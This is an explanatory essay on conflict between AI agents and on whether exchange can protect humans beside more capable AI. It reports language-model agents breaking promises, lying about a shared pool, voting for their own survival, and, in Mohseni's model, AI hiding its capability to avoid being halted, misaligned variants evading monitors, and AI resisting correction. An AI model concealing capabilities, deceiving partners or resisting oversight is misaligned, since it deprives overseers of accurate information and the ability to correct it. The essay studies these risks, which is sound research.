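The AI agents that trade or negotiate with each other today are mostly separate, and they often act for people who want different things. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use *conflict* to mean that agents with different goals fail to cooperate. They distinguish it from miscoordination, in which agents fail despite sharing a goal, and from collusion, in which agents cooperate where people want them to compete. Their examples of conflict include social dilemmas, military uses of AI, and coercion and extortion. Making each agent faithful to its user doesn't prevent conflict, because the users' interests may still clash.

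Researchers have run experiments in which AI agents have unequal abilities, powers, information and bargaining positions. They have often found that the more capable agent gets better terms, and they have seen agents break agreements. They haven't shown that unequal power changes an agent's goals.

### Breaking agreements at the right moment

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe. They negotiate each turn and then all move at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) let AI agents that had learned to play without communicating make contracts for the next turn. One kind of contract only ruled out attacks on each other, while the other fixed both sides' exact moves, which the agents chose by simulating the results and applying Nash's bargaining rule.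 In sets of 10,000 games, agents that could make contracts won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't.

At first the contracts were binding. When the researchers let agents break them, an agent that planned its moves assuming its partner would keep the contract won two to three times as often as agents that always kept theirs.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences against contract-breaking. Some agents stopped negotiating with any agent that had broken a contract. Others, called sanctioning agents, retaliated by choosing moves that maximised their own chance of winning minus the offender's. When most of the players were sanctioning agents, the contract-breakers won less often than the sanctioning agents did.

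The researchers then tuned a contract-breaker to do as well as possible against six sanctioning agents. It kept every contract until breaking one would gain it a lot and the other players had become too weak to retaliate much. With the no-attack contracts, it kept 99.8 per cent of its agreements. In the few games where it broke one, it did so on average at turn 82 of about 101. It won 53 per cent of those games, but overall it won only 1.7 per cent more often than the sanctioning agents.

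This agent was trying to win just as much on turn 1 as on turn 82, but the amount it could gain by cheating had changed, and so had how badly the others could hurt it afterwards. Only the sanctioning agents' goals changed in these games. They began to count an offender's success as a loss to themselves or, in the terms used earlier, the weight they gave to the offender's payoff fell from 0 to −1. The researchers had programmed that change in advance.

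Sanctions also harm the agents that impose them. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was only close to an equilibrium, so agents that kept learning might stop punishing others or start breaking contracts themselves.

### When one agent can take more than the others

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a resource. In one version, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left in the lake double every month, up to that limit, so the five can take a total of 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

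Each model played 15 times, five times in each of three equivalent settings. GPT-4o sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53.3 per cent of its runs, and Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7 per cent. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never did. When the agents could not talk to each other, the better models overused the resource by 22 per cent more.

Some newer models do better when all the agents are equal. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested eleven of them in a similar game and then gave one agent more power. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each can take up to $30 per round, and whatever they leave doubles, up to $120. The pool collapses if they leave less than $12. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves.

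A "boss" has the same limit as the others but moves last, after seeing what they took. A "king" also moves last and can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king first tells the others how large the pool is, and may lie. The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds for six of the models.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
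| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all eleven models, survival was 34.5 per cent lower with a boss than with equal agents, 72.7 per cent lower with a king, and 87.3 per cent lower with a king who could lie. Each figure in the table comes from only five runs, and Borah set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so the five runs may be nearly identical.

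A king gains very little by emptying the pool, so this is hard to explain as powerful agents exploiting weak ones. Suppose the three weaker agents take $15 each, which leaves $75. A king who also takes $15 earns 15/3 + 60/4 = 20, and the remaining $60 grows back to $120. A king who takes all $75 earns 25 but ends the game. Taking everything in the first round therefore earns the king 25 in total, while waiting until the twelfth round to do so earns 11 × 20 + 25 = 245.

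A purely selfish king with a little foresight would therefore protect the pool until the end. In the runs that lasted, the GPT-4o and o3 kings did roughly this, taking little at first and a large share in the final round. GPT-4o-mini's king took 96 per cent of what remained, and the pool never outlasted the first round. That group earned 42 in total, so even if its king got nearly all of that, it earned far less than the 258 that each of four equal agents had averaged.

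So in the worst cases the stronger agent destroyed the partnership and lost by doing so, rather than getting better terms. The models seem to have had the necessary knowledge, but they didn't act on it when they were king. When Borah asked them to choose between an immediate grab and a sustainable strategy that yielded more over several rounds, they answered correctly 92 to 96 per cent of the time.

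### When one negotiator is more capable

The more capable agent usually gains in negotiations. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models haggle over 50 real products, from electronics to houses. The researchers told the seller the wholesale cost and gave the buyer one of five budgets. Each of the nine models played both roles, against the other models and against itself, for up to 30 rounds per negotiation.

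To measure what a weak agent costs its user, Zhu and colleagues compared 39 deals that seven pairings had all completed. The baseline was DeepSeek-R1, one of the better negotiators, bargaining with itself. They then replaced one side with a weaker model:

| Weaker model | Price it paid as buyer | Price it got as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2% higher | 14% lower |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% higher | 8% lower |
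| Qwen2.5-14B | 1% higher | 7% lower |

The last column shows changes in price, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as the amount by which the seller earns less. The percentage loss of profit is larger. On average, DeepSeek-R1 sold at about 6 per cent below retail and GPT-3.5 at about 17 per cent below. If a product retails at $100 and costs the seller $75, the stronger seller makes a profit of about $19 and the weaker one about $8.

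Weak agents also accepted deals that were worse than no deal. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget in about 12 per cent of cases and sold below cost in about 8 per cent, although it had been instructed to reject such offers. In Nash's theory, a party gets less than it would have had alone only if the other can threaten it. These agents accepted less without any threat, because they couldn't reliably tell a bad deal from a good one.

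Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

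For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are considerable given the median price of $12. People with an Opus agent also completed about two more deals. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

People who got worse deals didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Inequity aversion can't break up a partnership if the person who gets less doesn't know it. This makes the partnership more stable but does little to help that person. The participants were colleagues trading small items for a week, and people might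 check prices more carefully if they had more to lose.

The gap also appears between more recent models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, an August 2026 study of supply-chain bargaining, GPT-5.2 earned $931 as the seller against GPT-5-mini. When the two swapped roles, GPT-5-mini earned $680 as the seller.

But a model that does well on general tests isn't always a good negotiator. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) had each model play 120 bargaining games as buyer and 120 as seller. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini had similar benchmark scores but very different bargaining results, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), GPT-4o was a far better seller than the older GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5 did extremely well as a buyer. These gaps shrank when the models negotiated in Indian languages.

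Bargaining theory predicts that an agent with a better outside option will win better terms, but language models don't reliably behave that way. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave buyers and sellers strong or weak alternatives and varied the time pressure. Sellers in a weak position still opened with very high prices, and models tended to concede more when they were in the stronger position. A high opening price may be a sensible bluff, but conceding more because of a better alternative is hard to explain. If A and B from the earlier example were models like these, A might gain nothing from being able to make 7 units elsewhere.

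Models seem able to use private information about a counterpart. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that use their knowledge of a counterpart's limits to set offers that take as much of the surplus as possible. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, some buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked. The seller then raised its price towards that figure, and the buyer sometimes paid more than the listed retail price.

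### Promises and alliances

Language models also break promises to equals. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) had groups of agents decide how much to contribute to a common pot. When all members of a group were copies of one model and couldn't talk, Claude cooperated 100 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 64 per cent, Grok 16 per cent and Qwen never. When agents could talk, Qwen made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3 per cent of them, about ten times the rate of any other model. Grok also contributed little, but it rarely deceived other agents about it.

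*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested frontier models in games where players publicly announce a move before choosing one, and found that the models readily broke promises for their own benefit. Each game lasted one round, so one would expect broken promises whether or not the players were equally strong.

More capable models aren't necessarily better partners. Larger models tended to manage GovSim's resources better, but *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length before answering often relied on others to contribute in public-goods games. An agent that works out the consequences of its actions may see why the group should cooperate, but it may also see that it can profit from the others' cooperation without cooperating itself.

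Unequal resources have received less attention. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) included ten games in which three players started with $20, $50 and $80. Like the promise games, these lasted only one round, so they can't show whether inequality would gradually weaken a partnership. The most direct test of the patience thresholds calculated earlier would be a repeated prisoner's dilemma with unequal payoffs, but there seems to be no published experiment in which language models play one.

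Games with more than two players allow weaker agents to combine against a stronger one. This may explain why, in *SPIN-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did much worse at Diplomacy when the players could negotiate. Negotiation had helped the agents that could do it in Kramár and colleagues' games, but their opponents there couldn't negotiate. If everyone can negotiate, a strong planner may lose more from the others' alliances than it gains from its own.

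*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) fits this explanation only loosely. Each model tested played 20 games, always as France. When players couldn't negotiate, OpenAI's o3 improved more than Kimi-K2 and outscored it by 3.1 points. With negotiation, the gap was only 0.65 points and could easily have been chance. The two models may also simply differ in how well they negotiate.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents repeatedly chose between restraint and attack. Adding a third agent raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. Many wars began early, before the agents had much of a record to judge one another by.

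*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated an alliance in which the United States, the strongest member, demands Greenland from Denmark, a weaker one. Eight models played 3,604 games. The underlying theory predicts that a purely self-interested United States would coerce Denmark if no other ally intervened, but in the English-language baseline the models cooperated 87 per cent of the time. When the researchers framed the situation in coercive terms, every model escalated more.

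### Has anyone shifted the balance of power midway?

No published experiment seems to have changed the relative power of two AI agents partway through a partnership while keeping everything else the same. Borah's kings have their power from the first round, so comparing separate groups with and without a king can't show what happens to an existing agreement between equals when one of them gains power.

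Piatti and colleagues did disrupt an existing community, by letting four GPT-4o agents manage the resource for three months and then adding a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent. In one run, the newcomer took a lot at first and then cut back after the others talked to it. But the newcomer had no special powers, and either its different instructions or the larger group could explain the decline.

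Power shifts constantly in Diplomacy as players win and lose territory. The tuned contract-breaking agent waited until its opponents had weakened before betraying them. By then the game was also nearly over, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributed.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) comes closest to Fearon's argument about declining states. It put language models in charge of rising and declining powers in simulated nuclear crises. In every game of this type, a model argued for acting before the balance shifted. However, the models had read in the scenario that the opportunity might not come again, and one cited this as its reason. That model was playing the *rising* power, which in Fearon's theory should wait because it will be stronger later. The models may have been responding more to the scenario's wording than to their strategic position.

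A cleaner and fairly cheap experiment would have two agents divide 12 units for ten rounds, with each getting 3 if they failed to agree. In half of the pairs, one agent's alternative would then rise to 7, and the agents would get no instructions on how to respond. If the split moved to 7 and 5, or to 8 and 4, the agents would be renegotiating as theory predicts. If they stopped reaching agreements, the partnership would have failed even though there was still a surplus to divide. In another version, the researchers could warn both agents of the change several rounds ahead and let the one whose position would weaken lock in a share early. The existing results don't make it obvious what language models would do.

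### Do these games reveal anything about goals?

A model promised 5 points in a prompt for defecting doesn't receive anything it could spend or enjoy. The payoff is part of a role, and the model's choice shows how it plays that role. Even in Anthropic's market, the employees received the money and goods.

If the payoffs acted as a model's goals, multiplying all of them by the same number should make no difference. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, for example, making every payoff ten times larger leaves the discount factor needed for cooperation unchanged at (50 − 30)/(50 − 10) = 0.5. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five commercial models at ten payoff scales and in five languages. Changing the scale alone substantially altered how often the models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models. The effect also depended on the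 language of the prompt.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) adapted GovSim so that agents could write and vote on their own laws, including laws that removed a member when there weren't enough fish to feed everyone. Seven of the eight models were less willing to pass such a law when it would remove them. Qwen 3.5 122B, for example, voted for its own proposal 85 per cent of the time when it would remove another agent and 3 per cent of the time when it would remove Qwen itself.

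This apparent goal of self-preservation depended on the wording of the prompt. Rehm held the law and the state of the lake fixed and varied a short note in the prompt. Some notes appealed to the voter's duty to the community and others to its own interest. One sentence could move support for the voter's own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. The notes had a large effect when fish were scarce but little effect when they were plentiful. If these models have a goal of surviving, they will give it up when a prompt tells them to care about the group.

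Prompts don't always have such a large effect. In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices these users had set. Whether the agent was Opus or Haiku mattered more. Zhu and colleagues, however, warn that models' behaviour is highly sensitive to prompts, and they deliberately did little to tune theirs. A weaker model with better instructions might therefore close some of the gap they found.

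Borah also looked at the reasoning that models wrote before they acted. When GPT-4o played the king, annotators judged its reasoning to be considerate of others in 90 per cent of samples if it had to be honest about the pool, but in only 50 per cent if it could lie. The model's parameters were the same in both cases. The difference came from its role, and nothing suggests that it would last once the role ended. In the training experiments described earlier, by contrast, models became greedier because training altered their parameters.

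This is only partly reassuring for anyone who depends on such an agent. A model that empties the pool because it has the role of king does as much damage as one that does so because it has developed a goal of getting more money. Changing the role or the instructions could be enough to fix the first model, but the second might keep looking for ways to take more.

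## Can exchange keep humans well off beside far more capable AI?

Some economists and heads of AI companies hope that people will prosper beside AI because the two will keep needing each other. AI systems depend on human workers, chip factories and power stations, so even an AI that didn't care about people would have a reason to treat them well. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses a bargaining model to examine whether mutual need would still protect people if AI became far more capable than them. Mohseni concludes that exchange protects people only while they have enough leverage, and that once they lose it, their welfare depends on whether the AI is aligned with them.

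### The parties and their payoffs

Mohseni treats humanity as one party and all AI systems as another, with the two dividing a fixed stock of resources such as land, energy and materials. If humans get a share x, their payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), which rises quickly at first and then levels off. Here s measures how productive resources are when humans use them. Before AI, humans had all the resources (x = 1) and s was 1, so their no-interaction baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63.

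AI makes resources more useful to people. If s rises to 10, a tenth of the resources gives humans 0.63 again, because 10 × 0.1 = 1.

The AI uses its own share to produce whatever it is aiming for. Its *capability*, k, is its output per unit of resources. It reaches full output only if humans get enough to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going, here a share of 0.05. If humans get less, the AI produces only a fraction of its full output, and Mohseni calls this fraction the AI's *independence*. Independence ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing without people, to 1, where it doesn't need them.

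Alignment is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to the human payoff, with the rest going to its own output. Each side may also lose something if bargaining fails. Humans would lose, even without violence, if the AI outbid them for land and energy. The two sides settle on a share using a version of Nash's rule that gives extra weight to the side with more *bargaining power*, which includes advantages such as patience and speed.

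### How a peaceful bargain can leave people worse off

An AI that cares nothing for people and has an independence of 0.5 could produce 0.5k alone. With human help it produces k(1 − x), where x is the humans' share of the resources, so it gains from any deal that gives them less than half. Humans do better than they did before AI if they get more than a tenth. A share of 0.3 would therefore benefit both sides, giving humans a payoff of 0.95 and the AI 0.7k.

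But they may not settle on 0.3. If bargaining fails, let humans lose half of their old payoff, which leaves them with 0.32, and let the AI lose nothing. The deal then depends on the AI's bargaining power:

| AI's bargaining power | Human share | Human payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (equal) | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 1 (complete) | 0.05 | 0.39 |

In the last two rows, humans get less than the 0.63 they had before AI. They accept because they would otherwise get 0.32. Nobody fights or breaks a promise, and the AI still depends on people for half of its output. B was in the same position in the earlier example, when A could wreck B's workshop.

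As the AI becomes more independent, even the best deal available to people gets worse. An indifferent AI never gives humans more than their help is worth to it:

| AI's independence | Largest share it would give | Human payoff from that share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

When independence is above 0.9, any deal that both sides prefer to going without each other leaves people with less than they had before. If several AIs competed for human partners, the human share could rise as far as the limits in the table, but no further.

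The AI's capability, k, doesn't affect these limits, because doubling it doubles both what the AI can make with people and what it can make without them. An extremely capable AI that still needs people to keep its power stations running would be a safer partner than a mediocre one that can do everything itself.

Exchange can fail long before the AI reaches the limit. Mohseni describes an illustrative path where the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all grow, along with what humans would lose if bargaining failed. With the numbers chosen for this path, people could in principle stay above their baseline until the AI's independence reached 0.67, but they fall below it at about 0.34 because the AI has gained so much bargaining power by then.

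People may also have leverage because they can harm the AI. If the AI doesn't need them, this is their only leverage, and in the example it is enough only if they could destroy more than a tenth of the AI's maximum output. Destroying 5 units would eliminate half the output of an AI with a capability of 10, but only a twentieth if its capability were 100. A deal that relied on this threat wouldn't be a mutualism, because the AI would do better if people didn't exist.

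In most of the paper, Mohseni assumes that the AI loses nothing in a dispute, which is more pessimistic for humans than it may seem. In the example, humans keep a payoff of 0.32 if bargaining fails. To get that much without the AI's help, they would need 38 per cent of the resources, leaving the AI with 62 per cent. Even a fully independent AI would then gain from a deal that gave humans 20 per cent of the resources and the use of its technology. The AI would have 80 per cent of the resources, and the human payoff would rise to 0.86. This is consistent with Mohseni's theorem, in which anything the AI loses in a dispute counts as human leverage. So people who hold land have leverage over an AI that doesn't need their work, but only while it can't take the land from them.

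### How much would the AI have to care?

Now suppose that the AI needs nobody, loses nothing in a dispute and has complete bargaining power. It will keep people above their old payoff only if it wants to. When humans have exactly a tenth of the resources, giving them slightly more costs the AI k units of output per unit of resources and raises the human payoff by 10/e, or about 3.68, per unit. An AI with alignment a gives these effects weights of 1 − a and a, so it gives more only if

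3.68a > k(1 − a), which simplifies to a > k/(k + 3.68).

The last column of the table shows this threshold. The column before it shows the minimum that Mohseni proves for any division of bargaining power.

| AI's capability (k) | Human productivity (s) | Minimum alignment, any bargaining power | Alignment needed if the AI has complete bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
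| 100 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

In the first three rows, the AI becomes more capable while people still produce the same amount from each unit of resources. As its capability grows, the AI gives up more output for each unit it leaves them, so it has to care about them more. In the last row, human productivity has grown as fast as the AI's capability, so people need only a hundredth of the resources, and the alignment they need from the AI stays at 0.73.

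The figures depend on the units. If the human payoff ran from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, the 3.68 would become 36.8, and an AI with a capability of 10 would need an alignment of only 0.21, so developers couldn't use 0.73 as a target. But in any units, the required alignment approaches 1 if k keeps growing and s doesn't.

A developer might also train an AI to pursue a measure that tracks human welfare imperfectly, such as approval ratings. Mohseni shows that this lowers the AI's effective alignment. If only a quarter of the measure reflects human welfare and the rest never changes, an AI that gives the measure a weight of 0.9 acts like one with an alignment of 0.69.

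The claim that AI would need near-perfect alignment depends on what Mohseni calls the *premise of insatiable goals*, which holds that as AI becomes more capable, the value it places on an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to the value people place on it. This might be true of an AI that wanted to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, but not of one that wanted to look after a particular library, because that AI would soon have everything it could use.

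Several writers on AI risk have argued that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. That supports part of the premise, but it doesn't show that AI systems will have open-ended goals, or that their use for resources will grow faster than technology reduces what people need. Mohseni replies that people will always need some land, food and energy, which is true, though the amount could become very small.

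To see how much the premise matters, Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters, once with the premise and once without it:

| | Exchange is enough | Alignment below 0.9 is enough | Alignment of 0.9 or more is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With insatiable goals | 36.8% | 21.1% | 42.1% |
| Without them | 36.8% | 63.2% | 0% |

These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities. Without the premise, people still often need the AI to care about them, but it never has to be close to perfectly aligned.

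### Halting AI, and AI that hides what it can do

The commitment problem arises here too, because people may foresee that a stronger AI will offer them less. Mohseni's version of the problem has two periods. After the first, people can either halt AI development and keep the present deal, or let the AI become more capable and bargain again. They halt if they expect the new deal to be worse for them, even when both sides could have gained from continuing.

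In one computed example, the AI's capability would rise from 2 to 100. Mohseni varied how independent the AI would become and how much bargaining power it would have, then counted the cases in which people halted even though some later deal would have left both sides better off.

| AI's alignment | Cases with a wasteful halt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | 0% |

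Moderate alignment makes wasteful halts more common because it improves the first deal. An AI with an alignment of 0.8 lets people have all the resources in the first period, so they have more to lose by continuing. An enforceable promise from the AI could prevent the waste. Its terms would depend on each side's power at the time, so people would get better terms by settling early.

People also need to know how capable an AI is before they can decide whether to halt it. Suppose they would halt any system they knew to be highly capable. If such a system values being allowed to continue at 10, and evaluators catch 40 per cent of attempts to hide capability, then pretending to be weak has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The system will pretend if it gives up less than 6 by doing so. An aligned system has at least as much reason to pretend as a misaligned one, so concealment isn't evidence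 of misalignment.

This result holds only if highly capable systems are rare enough that people let apparently weak ones continue. Evaluators in this example still catch 40 per cent of the capable systems, so Mohseni overstates the point a little in saying that evaluation then doesn't reveal capability. But the evaluators can't learn which of those systems are aligned. Mohseni recommends not basing the decision to halt on capability alone, because such a rule gives every capable system a reason to hide its capability.

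### Selection among AI systems

Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, so some variants spread and others disappear. Suppose aligned variants leave a tenth of their resources to people, misaligned ones leave nothing, and each kind spreads in proportion to what it keeps. Misaligned variants will then take over unless something penalises them. If monitors catch them 30 per cent of the time and remove half of their resources, they lose 15 per cent on average, more than the 10 per cent they gain by giving nothing. If monitors catch them only 15 per cent of the time, they lose 7.5 per cent on average and still spread faster than aligned variants.

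When AI systems do the monitoring, some of the monitors may be misaligned themselves. Mohseni assumes that the detection rate falls in proportion to the share of misaligned systems, which creates a tipping point. If the average penalty is 15 per cent when every monitor is aligned, the tipping point is a misaligned share of 1 − 0.10/0.15, or a third. Misaligned systems die out below that share and take over above it.

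A few generous systems wouldn't be enough to protect people either. When one AI gives resources to people, every other AI that cares about people benefits too, so each would rather leave the giving to another. AIs that give also grow more slowly. Mohseni proves that if systems grow by keeping resources, a single insufficiently aligned AI will eventually bring the human share down to the baseline level or below. On the illustrative path, the average human payoff falls below its baseline three-quarters of the way along if the mix of systems never changes, and less than a third of the way if selection is fast.

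Selection by developers may work quite differently from natural selection. Mohseni cites the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, who compare selection by developers to domestication. Farmers have bred docile cattle from dangerous ancestors, even though aggression may well benefit a wild bull. In Mohseni's model, retiring a misaligned system is a sanction, and can be the most severe one possible. In the example above, developers need to find only slightly more than 10 per cent of misaligned systems if they delete every one they find.

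But breeders have to be able to see the trait they are selecting, and a developer may find it much harder to tell which model is misaligned than a farmer does to tell which bull charges. The developer may also be reluctant to retire a misaligned model that brings in more sales, as El and Zou's deceptive models did in simulations.

### Who would have the leverage?

People don't all have the same leverage over AI. If an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until none is better off selling than it would be without a deal. This happens even if the AI can't do without the product. A group has leverage only if nobody can undercut it, for example because it controls the only factories that make a certain chip.

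In a computed example, 5 per cent of the population controls what an AI with a capability of 100 depends on. Even if the AI has no alignment, this elite stays above its baseline until the AI's independence reaches 0.92. At an independence of 0.5, the majority needs the AI to have an alignment of 0.81 to stay above its own baseline. The gap comes from Mohseni's assumptions that the majority bargains less effectively and would lose more in a dispute. If the majority matched the elite on both, it would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5.

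Controlling AI through its chips and data centres would therefore give leverage to whoever controls that hardware, and everyone else would depend on that group's goodwill. The same is true if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own. The second party in the model is then the tool's owners, and alignment measures how much they care about everyone else.

### What the argument assumes

Mohseni proves these results within the model. To conclude that people will actually lose their protection, Mohseni also has to assume several things about the future:

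- AI will need people less as it becomes more capable.
- The harm people can do to AI will shrink compared with what AI can produce.
- AI's bargaining power will grow, and so will people's losses if bargaining fails.
- AI variants that keep more resources will spread at the expense of those that keep fewer. Only the results on selection need this.
- AI will have insatiable goals. Only the claim about near-perfect alignment needs this.

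The first assumption matters most, and it could be wrong. To be fully independent of people, AI would need software that can do office work and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing, from mines to chip factories. New kinds of work for people might also keep appearing.

### Would people still have well-paid work?

Noah Smith (2024), an economics writer, argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. He bases this on *comparative advantage*, the principle that total output is higher when each task goes to whoever gives up least by doing it. In his example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 in that hour but has nothing more valuable to do. If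 the AI works as an engineer while the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 between them, compared with the $1,000 the AI produces if it sees the patient.

Smith argues that people will keep a comparative advantage in some tasks, no matter how cheap computing power or how abundant AI becomes. On this argument, a richer society finds more uses for AI, so using it for a low-value task always means giving up something better.

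This protects people only if something limits the supply of AI without also limiting what people need to live. Smith points out that motor vehicles replaced horses even though horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, because the land and care they required were more profitable elsewhere. If energy were all it took to make more computing power, AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. Smith thinks governments would probably intervene but may not need to, because chip factories are a separate bottleneck, and the cost of building one doubles about every four years. When he reposted the essay two years later, he said readers could take it as an argument for limiting the land and energy that data centres use.

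*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world of very strong AI. Mohseni answers more specifically that comparative advantage means people add something to what AI produces, but to stay above their baseline through exchange, they must add more than the share they need. In the earlier example, they would have to account for more than a tenth of the AI's full output. Even then, a worker whom others can easily replace would get little of the benefit.

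*We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, supports both sides to some extent. It models an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. A person's wage approaches what the computing power needed to do their work could earn elsewhere. If an AI needs 2 units of computing power to do an hour of somebody's work, and each unit could earn $15 elsewhere, that person's hourly wage approaches $30. As Smith would expect, wages therefore don't necessarily become low.

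But labour's share of the economy falls towards zero, because output grows with computing power. If workers earn 10 out of a total income of 20, and more computing power raises the total to 1,000 while wages stay the same, their share drops from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. A group that contributes so little has hardly any leverage, even if its members are paid well.

Restrepo also separates *bottleneck* work, which growth depends on, from *supplementary* work, which it doesn't. The economy automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) reports that Restrepo thinks much of today's work may never be automated because growth doesn't require it. That would keep people employed, but they couldn't get much by threatening to strike.

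Besides earning wages, people could also receive income from computing power if they owned it. Smith assumes in his argument that they do, but he worries that AI might one day successfully demand to own itself.

### Would AI have a reason to harm people, or to protect them?

Even if AI stops needing people, it may not harm them. As people matter less to the economy, getting rid of them becomes easier but also less useful, since they no longer stand in the way of anything. Hunter-gatherers today are far weaker than the states around them, but hardly anyone gains by attacking them. An AI with modest goals might get everything it wants from resources that people aren't using. In Mohseni's model, people would then lose nothing if bargaining failed. Mohseni accepts that the partnership would be over in that case, but that people would still have what they had before AI.

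Exchange can keep humans well off only if AI doesn't want what people have. Farmers wanted the land that hunter-gatherers used, and took most of it. An AI that wanted more energy could similarly leave people with less by outbidding them.

People may also want to be able to correct an AI, which gives even an AI with limited goals a reason to resist, since a correction might stop it from achieving those goals. Suppose control makes up a fifth of what people care about, the AI would otherwise achieve its goal fully, and people with complete control would correct it half the time. Mohseni shows that the AI then needs an alignment of at least 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71, for people to stay above their baseline. If they would correct it 90 per cent of the time, it needs 0.82. An AI must therefore care more about people to accept more effective oversight. This requirement doesn't grow with the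 AI's capability, unlike the one that comes from insatiable goals.

Reputation might give AI a reason to treat people well. In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) argues that AI systems will have to rely on one another, and that a system which discards people once they are weak will seem unreliable. Even today's most advanced AI will soon be outdated, so AI systems have reason to worry about how their partners treat the weak. Hendrycks concedes that reputation is "rarely an absolute deterrent".

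Unlike the harm people can do themselves, the loss from a damaged reputation can grow as fast as an AI's own output, because other AI systems also become more capable and so more valuable to work with. In the earlier example, a fully independent AI would have enough reason to look after people only if neglecting them meant losing more than a tenth of its output through missed cooperation.

It isn't clear that other AI systems would distrust one that neglected people, as Hendrycks expects. An AI could neglect people while keeping every promise to partners that can retaliate, and other systems might still trust it. Few people refuse to do business with a farmer because he slaughters his pigs. And if all AI systems abandoned people together, none would lose its reputation among the rest.

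Hendrycks also hopes that AI will become attached to particular people. In this theory, an AI weighs everyone's wellbeing by how much of its own "pattern" they carry, including its memories and projects. An AI that shared years of private history with someone would protect that person as part of itself, and many such AIs would together protect much of humanity.

This would produce alignment, so it doesn't show that exchange can replace alignment. It may also produce too little of it. In the simplest version of Hendrycks's formula, everyone who carries a memory gets an equal share of the credit for it. If a fifth of an AI's pattern consists of memories it shares with only one person, that person's wellbeing gets a weight of 0.1 and the AI's own gets 0.9. No single person could ever count for more than the AI itself, but an AI with insatiable goals would have to care almost entirely about people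 to keep them well off. Hendrycks only predicts that highly capable systems will come to value things in this way.

### What happens to institutions that no longer need people?

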